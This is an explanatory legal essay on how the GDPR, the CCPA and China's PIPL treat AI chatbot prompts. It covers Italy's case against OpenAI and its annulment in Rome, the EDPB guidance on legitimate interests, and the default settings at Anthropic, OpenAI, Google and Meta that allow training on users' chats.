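# Consent, encryption and anonymization duties for AI prompts under the GDPR, the CCPA and China's PIPL

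## Prompts as personal data and the three laws

A prompt is whatever a user sends to an AI model: typed text, a file, an image, speech. Most users reach their model through a cloud service, so their prompts travel to computers controlled by another organisation, the provider. People write prompts about their illnesses, contracts they are still negotiating, and things friends told them in confidence. Data protection law largely determines what the provider may do with this information. Three statutes apply in some of the largest markets: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), or GDPR; the California Consumer Privacy Act, or CCPA; and China's Personal Information Protection Law, or PIPL. Legislators drafted all three before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so regulators have had to fit prompts into existing legal categories.

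The most important category is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The CCPA and the PIPL use the term "personal information" for roughly the same thing.

### The life of a prompt

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot whether her sister, who has just learned that she has multiple sclerosis, has to tell her landlord. In the prompt, the woman names the village where her sister runs the only bakery.

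The provider's app collects the text on her phone. The phone then encrypts the text, scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it, and sends it over the internet. This is called encryption in transit. The phone company can see that she is contacting the provider and roughly how much data they exchange, but it cannot read the words.

The provider's servers decrypt the question on arrival, because an ordinary language model cannot work on encrypted text. The question is then in readable form in a server's memory. Software splits it into tokens (short pieces of text, each with its own number) and feeds the numbers to the model, which produces its answer one token at a time. Anyone with the token list can turn the numbers back into words, so they do not conceal the question. Protecting data while a computer is working on it is called encryption in use, and it requires special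 hardware or special mathematics.

Many providers also automatically check the prompt and the answer for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons. A question about a landlord will normally pass, but if a check flags it, a copy may go to a human reviewer.

The provider then usually saves the exchange in a chat log, a record of prompts and answers, with an account identifier and the time. The log lets the woman reopen the conversation next week. Providers commonly encrypt the disks that hold such logs (encryption at rest). This helps if somebody steals a disk, but does much less against an intruder or an employee who comes in through the provider's own systems, because those systems hold the keys.

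What happens next depends on the service and its settings. Staff or contractors may read samples of the log to judge the quality of the answers. The provider may also copy conversations into a data set for training a later model, perhaps after removing names. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output more closely matches the examples, and models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them.

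Each of these steps counts as processing if the prompt is personal data. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, and its examples include collection, storage, consultation, use and erasure. The PIPL's list is much the same in Creemers and Webster's translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). Neither definition sets a minimum duration, so a provider that keeps no log has still processed the prompt.

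Responsibility falls mainly on the controller, the party that decides why and how the data is processed (a "business" in the CCPA, a "personal information handler" in the PIPL). The woman in Lyon uses a consumer chatbot on her own account, so the provider is the controller throughout. A company that rents servers to the provider, or supplies it with reviewers, is ordinarily a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf (a "service provider" in the CCPA, an "entrusted party" in the PIPL). If an employer buys the service for its staff, the employer is typically the controller and the AI provider its processor, under a contract that limits what the provider may do. But if the provider uses those same prompts to train its own models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

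The woman has no duties under the three laws, even though she has disclosed her sister's diagnosis to a company. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, the PIPL exempts personal and family affairs, and the CCPA binds only businesses and those who receive data from them. Under the GDPR's preamble, the exemption does not extend to whoever provides the means for the household activity, in this case the chatbot company.

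### Whose data a prompt contains

No name appears in the bakery prompt, and it is still personal data about two people.

One is the author. The provider knows her account, probably her email address, and the internet address of her phone, and EU law expressly lists online identifiers among the things that can make a person identifiable. Even "What is the capital of Peru?" becomes personal data once a log links it to an account, because it then records what a particular person wanted to know and when. The CCPA reaches the same result through a slightly different definition, which covers information that "could reasonably be linked" to a particular consumer or household. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, this includes inferences about a person's preferences and characteristics.

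The other is the sister, who has no account with the provider and may never learn that the conversation took place. Anyone who knows the village can work out who she is, because a village has few bakeries. Her diagnosis is also sensitive data. All three laws give such data extra protection, though each has its own list of what counts and its own form of protection.

Until the end of 2026, her position in California would be weaker than her sister's, because the CCPA's right to deletion has covered only data that a business collected from the person concerned. Governor Newsom signed a bill on 27 September 2026 that removes this limit from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026). The agency had in mind companies that add purchased data to their records. On its face, though, the change should also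 help people whom users describe in prompts, if they find out and the provider can verify who they are and locate the passage.

Some prompts fall outside one or more of the three laws. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a company's unreleased accounts, even if highly confidential, are not personal data unless they also contain information about an individual. The GDPR also does not apply to the dead, whereas the PIPL lets next of kin exercise certain rights over a dead relative's data. The CCPA excludes publicly available information, but the GDPR has no general exclusion of this kind.

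Whether a provider can take a prompt outside the law by removing the identifying parts depends on how thoroughly it removes them. Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with additional information that is kept separately. An example is a chat log with random numbers in place of account names, where the table matching numbers to names is in another database. The log remains personal data for the provider that holds the table. Anonymous data no longer concerns an identifiable person, and the GDPR and the PIPL do not apply to it. Under the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, and courts have had to work out this test in detail. Replacing the Lyon woman's account name with a number would plainly not make her prompt anonymous, because the village and the bakery are still in the text.

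The PIPL and the CCPA use similar terms for different concepts, which can mislead anyone comparing the statutes. "De-identification" in the PIPL means what the GDPR calls pseudonymisation, while "deidentified" is the CCPA's closest term to "anonymous".

### The GDPR, the CCPA and the PIPL

The European Union adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Under Article 3, it covers providers with an establishment in the Union, wherever their servers are, and providers elsewhere that offer services to people in the Union, paid or free, or monitor their behaviour there. A provider is not covered merely because Europeans can open its website. Independent supervisory authorities in the member states enforce the law. Article 83 allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the law's basic principles, including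 the rules on consent. The limits are halved, to €10 million or 2%, for breaches of the security duties in Article 32.

California passed the CCPA in 2018. Voters strengthened it in 2020 and created the agency that now helps to enforce it, with the amendments taking effect in 2023. It protects California residents, including employees and job applicants. Unlike the other two laws it has a size threshold. It applies to for-profit businesses that operate in California and meet at least one of three conditions:

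- gross annual revenue of $26.625 million or more
- buying, selling or sharing the personal data of 100,000 or more residents or households
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing residents' data

"Sharing" here means disclosing personal data for targeted advertising across different sites and services. So a chatbot company with a million Californian users could fall outside the CCPA if it has little revenue and does not buy, sell or share personal data.

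The state's Attorney General and the California Privacy Protection Agency, now branded CalPrivacy, enforce the CCPA separately (BakerHostetler, *California Privacy in 2026*, 2026). The statute sets maximum fines of $2,500 per violation and $7,500 where the violation is intentional or involves someone the business knows to be under 16 (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Civil Code § 1798.155*, 2026). Inflation adjustments raised these to $2,663 and $7,988 in January 2025, according to Cole and Ocampo's *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (2025), and the next adjustment is due in January 2027. These amounts are far smaller than the European maximums, but the total is not capped. If a regulator counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, fines at the lower rate could reach $266.3 million. Individuals cannot sue over most violations, but after certain data breaches they can sue for between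 $107 and $799 per person per incident, or for their actual losses if those are greater.

China's legislature passed the PIPL on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Article 3 covers the processing of people's data within China's borders, as well as processing abroad where the purpose is to provide products or services to people inside China or to analyse or assess their behaviour. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates enforcement, with other ministries and local governments responsible for their own fields. The CAC is also the country's main AI regulator. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes how the CAC's 2023 rules on public generative AI services incorporate the PIPL's obligations.

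The PIPL has two tiers of penalties. In ordinary cases, the authorities order the provider to correct the problem and confiscate any unlawful income, and they impose a fine of up to 1 million yuan only if the provider refuses to comply. In grave cases, the maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, though the article does not specify whether that means revenue in China or worldwide. The authorities can also suspend the business and fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each.

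More than one of these laws can apply to the same prompt. The CCPA protects California residents even while they are temporarily out of the state. If a Californian on holiday in Lyon uses a large American chatbot, and the company offers its service in Europe, the GDPR applies as well because she is in the Union.

### Needing a ground, or only giving notice

The three laws differ most in their starting point. Under the GDPR and the PIPL, processing personal data is unlawful unless the controller has a legal basis, which is one of a list of permitted grounds that includes consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count. The PIPL requires consent to be voluntary, explicit and given with full knowledge.

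| Ground | GDPR, Article 6 | PIPL, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | For one or more specific purposes | Yes |
| Contract | Necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps the person requests beforehand | Necessary to conclude or perform a contract with the person; also staff management under lawful labour rules and collective contracts |
| Legal duty | Necessary to comply with a legal obligation | Necessary for statutory duties, responsibilities or obligations |
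| Emergencies | Necessary to protect someone's vital interests | Necessary in a sudden public health incident, or to protect life, health or property in an emergency |
| Public tasks | Necessary for a task in the public interest or under official authority | No separate ground; statutory duties cover part of this |
| Legitimate interests | Necessary for the interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's interests or rights override them | None |
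| News reporting | No separate ground | Within a reasonable scope, in the public interest |
| Information already public | No separate ground | Within a reasonable scope, if the disclosure was lawful |
| Anything else | None | Other circumstances in laws and administrative regulations |

The row on legitimate interests matters most for AI companies because this flexible GDPR ground needs no consent and has no equivalent in the PIPL. In the bakery example, the provider can plausibly argue that it has to process the author's words to perform its contract with her, but it has no contract with the sister. In Europe, it can try to rely on legitimate interests for the sister's data, though her diagnosis is health data and needs a further exception under Article 9. In China, a literal reading of the PIPL would seem to require the sister's consent, even though she does not know about the conversation.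 Article 29 would make that a separate consent, covering this one act and not bundled with other terms.

In California, by contrast, a business may generally collect and use personal data without any listed ground, as long as it gives notice. The rule, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, requires the business to tell people, at or before collection, what categories of data it collects, for what purposes, and whether it sells or shares them. The purposes must be ones that the person would reasonably expect, or that are compatible with those expectations and disclosed, or that the person agreed to, and the processing must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to them. The Attorney General relied on these limits in a case against the health site Healthline Media, which ended in a settlement. As BakerHostetler recounts, the state argued that targeting advertisements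 with sensitive health information was incompatible with the company's stated purposes.

Beyond that, it is up to the individual to object. Californians can opt out of the sale or sharing of their data and limit certain uses of sensitive data. A bill to restrict the sale and sharing of location, biometric and other sensitive information would have moved the state away from this model. The governor vetoed it, saying the "categorical ban" went too far, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

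### Consent and encryption are not universal duties

None of the three laws requires consent and encryption whenever a company handles personal data. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing data under the GDPR and one of seven under the PIPL. The PIPL requires it more often in practice, because it does not include legitimate interests as a ground and requires separate consent for sensitive data and for passing data to another controller. The CCPA requires prior consent only in certain situations, such as selling the data of a child under 16.

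Similarly, none of the three laws requires encryption in every case. Article 32 of the GDPR lists it as an example of a security measure to be used "as appropriate" to the risk. Article 51 of the PIPL comes closer to requiring it. Controllers must adopt "corresponding technical security measures such as encryption, de-identification, etc.", but the choice of measures depends on the purpose, the type of data and the danger to the individual. The CCPA requires reasonable security and encourages encryption indirectly, since people can generally sue over stolen data only if the business had left it unencrypted.

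None of the three laws imposes a general duty to anonymise prompts. But the GDPR forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and the PIPL requires deletion once the purpose is achieved. A provider that wants to keep old conversations therefore has a strong reason to anonymise them, or at least to claim that it has.

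## Italy's case against ChatGPT and the legal basis for training on chats

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and fined its maker, OpenAI, €15 million in 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The case was therefore the closest Europe had come to a ruling on whether a provider may train models on its users' chats without their consent, but it did not settle the question.

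### The bug and the ban

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations instead of their own. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, traces this to faulty code that copied some pairs of prompts and answers into other users' queues. The bug could also reveal names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. It affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including up to 440 people in Italy, and OpenAI fixed it the same day. ChatGPT titles conversations by subject, so if the woman in Lyon had been among those affected, the title alone might have disclosed her sister's illness.

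The Garante learned of the bug from the press and soon widened its investigation. It suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and had not told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about real people and that nothing stopped young children from signing up. On 30 March it issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then cut off access there, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

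On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban on nine conditions. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining the training to users and non-users
- let non-users object to the use of their data
- let people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was impossible
- show users the notice before they registered
- stop citing its contract with users as the ground for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interests
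- give users an easy way to object, if it chose legitimate interests
- ask users their age
- submit a plan for verifying ages
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante

The condition that processing be necessary for a contract matters most for prompts. ChatGPT can answer a question without anyone later training a model on it, so the training is hardly necessary for the contract. OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis and added an opt-out form. The Garante had offered OpenAI that option, so in 2023 the regulator evidently did not think the GDPR ruled out training without consent.

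### The €15 million decision

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024. It found five violations.

| Violation | GDPR articles | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not report the March 2023 breach to the Garante | 33 | €320,000 |
| It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT | 5(2), 6 | €9 million, together with the next two |
| It did not properly inform users and non-users about training | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | Included above |
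| It had no system for verifying users' ages | 24, 25(1) | Included above |
| It ran the media campaign without the Garante's agreement, and in a form unlikely to reach the public | 83(5)(e) | €5.68 million |

More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's botched publicity campaign, which consisted mainly of a newspaper interview, advertisements in two newspapers and a web page. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online. The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023.

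The Garante found that OpenAI violated the GDPR by finishing the first draft of its legitimate-interests assessment on 24 February 2023, nearly three months after it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A controller must choose its legal basis before it starts processing, and Article 5(2) requires it to be able to prove that it complies with the GDPR's principles. Commentators, including the Cross-Border Data Forum, often describe the decision more broadly, as a finding that OpenAI trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis.

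OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had begun as a research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered it and begun using it as a service. The Garante replied that the company's intention to offer a service is what counts, and that OpenAI had plainly offered a free website worldwide from the first day. This seems right, because otherwise a company could delay its legal duties by saying it had not expected its product to become popular.

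The Garante did not rule on whether legitimate interests could justify the training. It regarded this as a continuing matter and sent the file to the Irish authority, along with the complaint about ChatGPT's false statements.

The transparency finding concerns prompts more directly. OpenAI's privacy policy of March 2023 listed purposes such as improving its services and conducting research. The Garante thought an ordinary reader would not realize from this that the company trained models on chats. OpenAI pointed to a pop-up, in place since launch, which warned that its AI trainers might review conversations to improve its systems. The Garante answered that such information belongs in the privacy policy first and a pop-up can only supplement it. This view is rather formal, since many more people see a pop-up than read a privacy policy.

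### The Rome judgment

The GDPR's one-stop shop rule lets a company with users across Europe avoid dealing with dozens of authorities about the same processing. Under Article 56, the authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment is the lead authority for its cross-border processing. The lead authority conducts the case and consults the other authorities concerned under Article 60. The rule doesn't cover a company with no EU establishment, so each national authority can act against it on its own territory.

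OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings 20 days earlier, on 26 January, and took another nine months to decide.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, the first being that the Garante had lost its power to decide. The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires an establishment in the middle of a case, so both sides relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no one has yet made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing infringements. It had kept those it considered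 complete before 15 February 2024, such as the failure to report the breach, and sent the others to Ireland.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled in favour of OpenAI. Judge Damiana Colla pointed out that the EDPB had described the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing infringements, which leaves room for others. She also objected that, under the Garante's reading, a court would have to examine what kind of infringement had taken place before it knew which authority was allowed to examine it, and two authorities could end up with parts of one case. Other national authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland. She annulled the whole decision, including the order for a new campaign, and did not consider the remaining nine grounds. Three of those concerned the legal basis, transparency and age checks, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had committed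 these violations.

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by the law professor Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga, criticises the judge's reasoning. She held that Italy had lost its power over OpenAI's early conduct, but she did not explain how Ireland could have acquired it. The deadline for reporting the breach ran out on 23 March 2023, one day before the Irish subsidiary existed. If Ireland has no power over events that old, no authority does. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports Christakis and Monga's warning that any foreign company could do the same by launching without an EU office, then opening one in a country of its choice before an investigation ends. The judge clearly expected the case to continue in Dublin, because she wrote that the Garante should have transferred it there. Christakis and Monga think the Italian courts should ask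 the EU's Court of Justice whether the Irish authority could punish the early violations.

### What Italy and Ireland did next

The Garante could have appealed to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's supreme court, and PPC Land still considered an appeal possible in June 2026. No appeal appears to have been reported since. Italian procedure ordinarily allows six months from publication, so the deadline has probably passed. The Garante has removed the decision from its website and says the removal is temporary.

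Ireland's Data Protection Commission has not announced a decision on the file that Italy sent. It wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it had continued to regulate the training of generative models by large technology firms based in Ireland. In 2025 it announced a new inquiry into the social network X for training AI models on its users' data, but none into OpenAI. A further inquiry into X followed in February 2026, after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people.

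Ireland has achieved more through negotiation and court action. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes how the Irish authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection form and some identifying details removed. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned public posts. Training on private chatbot conversations is harder for a provider to justify, because users never meant the public to see them.

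### Applying the legitimate-interests test to chat logs

The talks with Meta also led the Irish authority to ask the EDPB for a common European position. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, which also covers when a trained model counts as anonymous. The opinion sets out a three-step test for training on the basis of legitimate interests, without approving or prohibiting the practice. A company has to pass all three steps, and national authorities decide the outcome case by case. A later EDPB digest of more than 60 decisions, which the law firm DLA Piper discusses in its *Innovation Law Insights* (2026), has the same emphasis on details. A company can invoke legitimate interests, but whether it succeeds depends on exactly what it does.

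**Interest.** The company must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users, and the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify. A provider that wants its chatbot to give fewer wrong answers should easily meet this requirement. OpenAI also told the Garante that it was building safe AI for the benefit of all humanity. That aim seems too broad to be useful here, since almost any use of data could be said to serve it.

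**Necessity** is more difficult to show. The training must serve the provider's legitimate interest, there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it as effectively, and the amount of personal data must be proportionate. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first and largest stage of training came from public sources, with the rest licensed or produced in-house. It used chats at a later stage, called fine-tuning, to adjust how the model behaves. A provider could instead pay people to write practice conversations, or use only the chats of volunteers. The best reply is that paid writers do not behave like real users and volunteers may differ from everyone else, so the provider would miss many of the mistakes its model makes in ordinary use. That is a reasonable argument for training on a filtered sample of chats, but a much weaker one for keeping every conversation for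 years in case it proves useful.

The final requirement is a balancing test, which the company fails if the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh its own interest. The EDPB told authorities to consider the kind of data involved, the possible effects on people, what they could reasonably expect, and what the company does to reduce the harm. The kind of data weighs against the use of chat logs because people confide in chatbots. Users' expectations depend heavily on what the provider tells them, but the EDPB added that a notice that meets the legal requirements does not by itself mean people expect the processing.

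Precautions count in the provider's favour if they go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI told the Garante that it separated chats from accounts, filtered out personal identifiers, and had human reviewers exclude any remaining chats with identifiable or sensitive information. These measures are substantial if they work. But a filter that looks for names and telephone numbers would miss the Lyon prompt, which mentions a village and its only bakery, and human review involves a stranger reading the conversation.

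The interests of the sister with multiple sclerosis are the hardest to weigh against the provider's. She would probably be astonished to learn that her diagnosis was in a training set. The provider also needs an Article 9 exception for her health data, however strong its legitimate interests are. The EDPB left Article 9 out of its detailed analysis. In a 2023 case about Meta, however, the Court of Justice held that Article 9's prohibition covers the whole dataset if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection. Read strictly, this would make it unlawful to train on almost any large collection of unfiltered chats unless an exception applied.

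### The right to object

A provider that relies on legitimate interests must also respect Article 21, which lets a person object at any time "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The provider must then stop processing that person's data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests or unless it needs the data for a legal claim. It must tell people about this right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

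A setting that turns off training gives users more control than Article 21 does, because they need no reasons and the provider cannot refuse. The EDPB listed such an unconditional opt-out among the measures that can shift the balancing test in the provider's favour, particularly if people can use it before training starts. The timing matters because a conversation's influence is very hard to remove from a finished model, even though the conversation itself is easy to delete from a log.

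OpenAI's users could opt out from the beginning, at first by writing to support staff and from February 2023 through an online form. Non-users had no such option until the Garante intervened. The Garante also criticised OpenAI for not stating in its notice which legitimate interests it was pursuing, since people cannot easily object to a justification they have never seen. Even a perfect form would not help someone like the sister much, because she does not know about the conversation.

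### What the ChatGPT taskforce wrote about prompts

The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT, and published its findings in May 2024 as the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. The taskforce did not demand that providers get consent before training on prompts, although some summaries say it did. It noted that OpenAI trained on prompts, uploaded files and feedback, relied on legitimate interests, and let users opt out. It added that OpenAI must in any case inform users clearly and demonstrably that it may train on what they enter, and that this information counts in the balancing. Balancing is part of the legitimate-interests test and has no role when a provider relies on consent, so the taskforce was evidently treating legitimate interests as a possible ground.

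The taskforce was stricter about responsibility. In its view, a company that opens a chatbot to the public must assume that people will eventually type in personal data, and it cannot use its terms of service to make them responsible for this. OpenAI's pop-up advised users not to share sensitive information. The taskforce's view was that such advice may be sensible but does not relieve the company of its duties when users ignore it.

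These were preliminary views, given while the investigations were still under way. They are not binding, and the move to Ireland has since superseded much of the work they were meant to guide.

### Consent or legitimate interests

The best-known advocate of requiring consent is noyb, the Vienna campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, which has fought Meta's training plans. It relies on the same 2023 judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that Meta could not use legitimate interests to personalise advertising without its users' consent, and doubted that "product improvement" would justify processing on such a scale. The group argues that if a social network cannot use its members' activity to choose advertisements for them without their consent, it can hardly claim a stronger right to train an AI model on that activity.

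The argument, which noyb developed mainly for social media, is even stronger for chats, because the user is logged in and looking at the screen, so the provider can ask for consent. OpenAI told the Garante that consent for AI training involves practical difficulties. This is plainly true of text copied from millions of websites. Asking the company's own account holders seems to pose no such difficulty, and the main obstacle there is presumably that many would refuse.

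OpenAI, by contrast, argued that better and safer models benefit the company, its users and society, that its precautions keep the effect on any one person small, and that regulators' guidance supports legitimate interests as a basis for AI training. This argument has since gained some support in the courts. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in interim proceedings, refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. The European Commission has also proposed writing a similar position into the GDPR. But neither the Cologne ruling nor the Irish settlements dealt with private conversations, where users most expect confidentiality.

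Users also cannot consent on behalf of the other people who appear in their chats, so consent solves less than its supporters suggest. Even a provider that asked every user for consent would in practice have to rely on legitimate interests for those other people's data.

Under the current texts, consent probably isn't required for all training on chats. A provider has a fair case under legitimate interests if it prominently tells adult users what it does, lets them refuse beforehand without giving reasons, and reliably filters out sensitive details and other people's data. Its case is weak if it trains on whatever people type and only mentions this in a privacy policy. Canadian regulators, who apply a different law, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land.

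## Chatbot settings that let providers train on conversations

The large American chatbot companies train on consumers' conversations unless the user turns a setting off. Under European law, a setting that is on by default can serve as the opt-out if the company's legal basis for training is legitimate interests, but it does almost nothing to establish consent if the company relies on consent instead. Anthropic's 2025 change to the terms of its chatbot Claude is a useful test case because the company has published most of the details.

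### Anthropic's pop-up

In early 2025, Anthropic told users that it would not train on their chats unless its safety systems flagged a chat, the user reported it, or the user opted in. Anthropic changed this policy in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, and said it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, called this a move from opt-in to opt-out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

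Anthropic's existing users saw a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", with a big black "Accept" button. A line about training on chats appeared below the button in smaller print, next to a switch already set to "On". The Verge's reporter warned that many people would click "Accept" without reading the rest (Field (2025), in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*).

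Users could click "Not now" to postpone the decision until a deadline. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported the deadline as 28 September 2025, and Anthropic later moved it to 8 October. After that, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude. They could choose "off", and Anthropic announced no penalty for doing so.

Anthropic's policy change covered both new and resumed chats. If someone had started a conversation while the earlier policy ruled out training and resumed it in November, the conversation became available for training, apparently including the older part.

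Anthropic excluded Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and its API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, from the training setting. The setting therefore applies to a lawyer's paid personal Max plan but not to a Claude for Work account bought by a law firm.

Anthropic also lengthened its retention period to five years for users who allowed training, and kept its "existing 30-day data retention period" for those who didn't. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the 30 days start when a user deletes a chat, so a chat that nobody deletes can stay in the account much longer. The same page describes the five-year copies as "de-identified". If the safety systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic can keep it for two years and the scores from its automated checks for seven.

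The opt-out was still in the policy dated 10 September 2026, which ConductAtlas, a website that monitors companies' terms, captured that October (*Anthropic Privacy Policy*). Even when users opt out, Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve its models, as well as anything users report or rate. Clicking the thumbs-down button can let Anthropic use the entire conversation.

### Defaults at OpenAI, Google and Meta

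Anthropic's competitors have similar arrangements. The table draws on Anthropic's pages, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which Google last updated in October 2026. Google's setting is on by default, according to *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026).

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the setting | Help improve our AI models | Improve the model for everyone | Keep activity |
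| Starting position | On, in the 2025 pop-up | On for Free, Plus and Pro | On |
| Chat history if the user turns it off | Stays | Stays | Google keeps new chats for 72 hours |
| What the company may still use to improve models | Flagged chats; chats the user rates or reports | Chats the user rates; sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats |
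| Business products | Excluded | Excluded by default | Different terms may apply |

Google's setting is the least favorable to users of the three, because Gemini users who refuse training also lose their saved chat history, while ChatGPT users can refuse and keep theirs. With the setting on, Google deletes chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but it keeps a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer has read it, even when the user deletes it sooner.

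Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on people's questions to its assistant, Meta AI, and on adults' public posts. Europeans can object to both through a form rather than a switch in their settings. Meta does not train on private messages between friends unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, a qualification it added in March 2026. One member of a group chat can therefore make another member's message available for training.

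*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) using questions based mainly on the CCPA. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The companies may also train on uploaded files and on health or biometric information that people disclose. The finding about default training is tentative because the study relied on documents, which cannot confirm what a company does with its data, and because the policies often lacked essential information.

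### The switch as consent under the GDPR

Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 adds that the company must be able to prove it obtained consent, and that a request for consent must stand out from other matters in the same document. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. In judging whether consent was freely given, an authority must consider whether the company made its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need.

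The leading case on preset choices is *Planet49*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in October 2019. A German company of that name ran an online lottery. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box accepting advertising cookies, which players could untick before pressing the button to take part. The Court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because nobody can tell whether the player agreed, didn't read the text or never noticed the box. Pressing the lottery button wasn't consent to the cookies either, since consent must be specific.

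Anthropic's pop-up also had the training switch already on and a button whose main purpose was something else. Some users surely read the line about training and were happy to leave the switch on, but their clicks look the same in Anthropic's records as those of users who just wanted to close the window. If treated as consent, these clicks would fail the requirement to be unambiguous, and probably the requirement to be specific.

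Anthropic's request for consent does better on the other requirements. The line about training was in plain language, and people who refused could continue to use Claude. It is less clear whether withdrawing consent is as easy as giving it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* tells users to open a menu, then Settings, then Privacy, and then turn off the switch. Withdrawing therefore takes four steps, while consenting took one click, although a regulator might accept a permanent switch in a fairly obvious place. Google's "Keep activity" setting would have more difficulty meeting the requirement that consent be freely given, because people who refuse also lose their history.

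Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems with a separate question about training and two equally prominent buttons, "yes" and "no".

### Symmetrical choices in California

The CCPA defines consent in nearly the same words as the GDPR, but adds that accepting general terms of use is not consent if the terms mix data processing with unrelated matters. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern, an interface that substantially impairs people's ability to choose, is not consent either, even if the company did not intend that effect.

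The state's regulations also require symmetry in choice, meaning that the path to the more private option must not be longer, harder or slower than the path to the less private one. A "yes" button that is bigger or brighter than the "no" button breaks this rule.

California enforced the requirement in March 2025, when Honda agreed to pay $632,500 to settle several alleged violations. One was that visitors to its website could accept advertising cookies in one step but needed two to refuse them. Anthropic's pop-up had the same imbalance, because users could accept training with one click but had to turn off the switch and then click "Accept" to refuse it.

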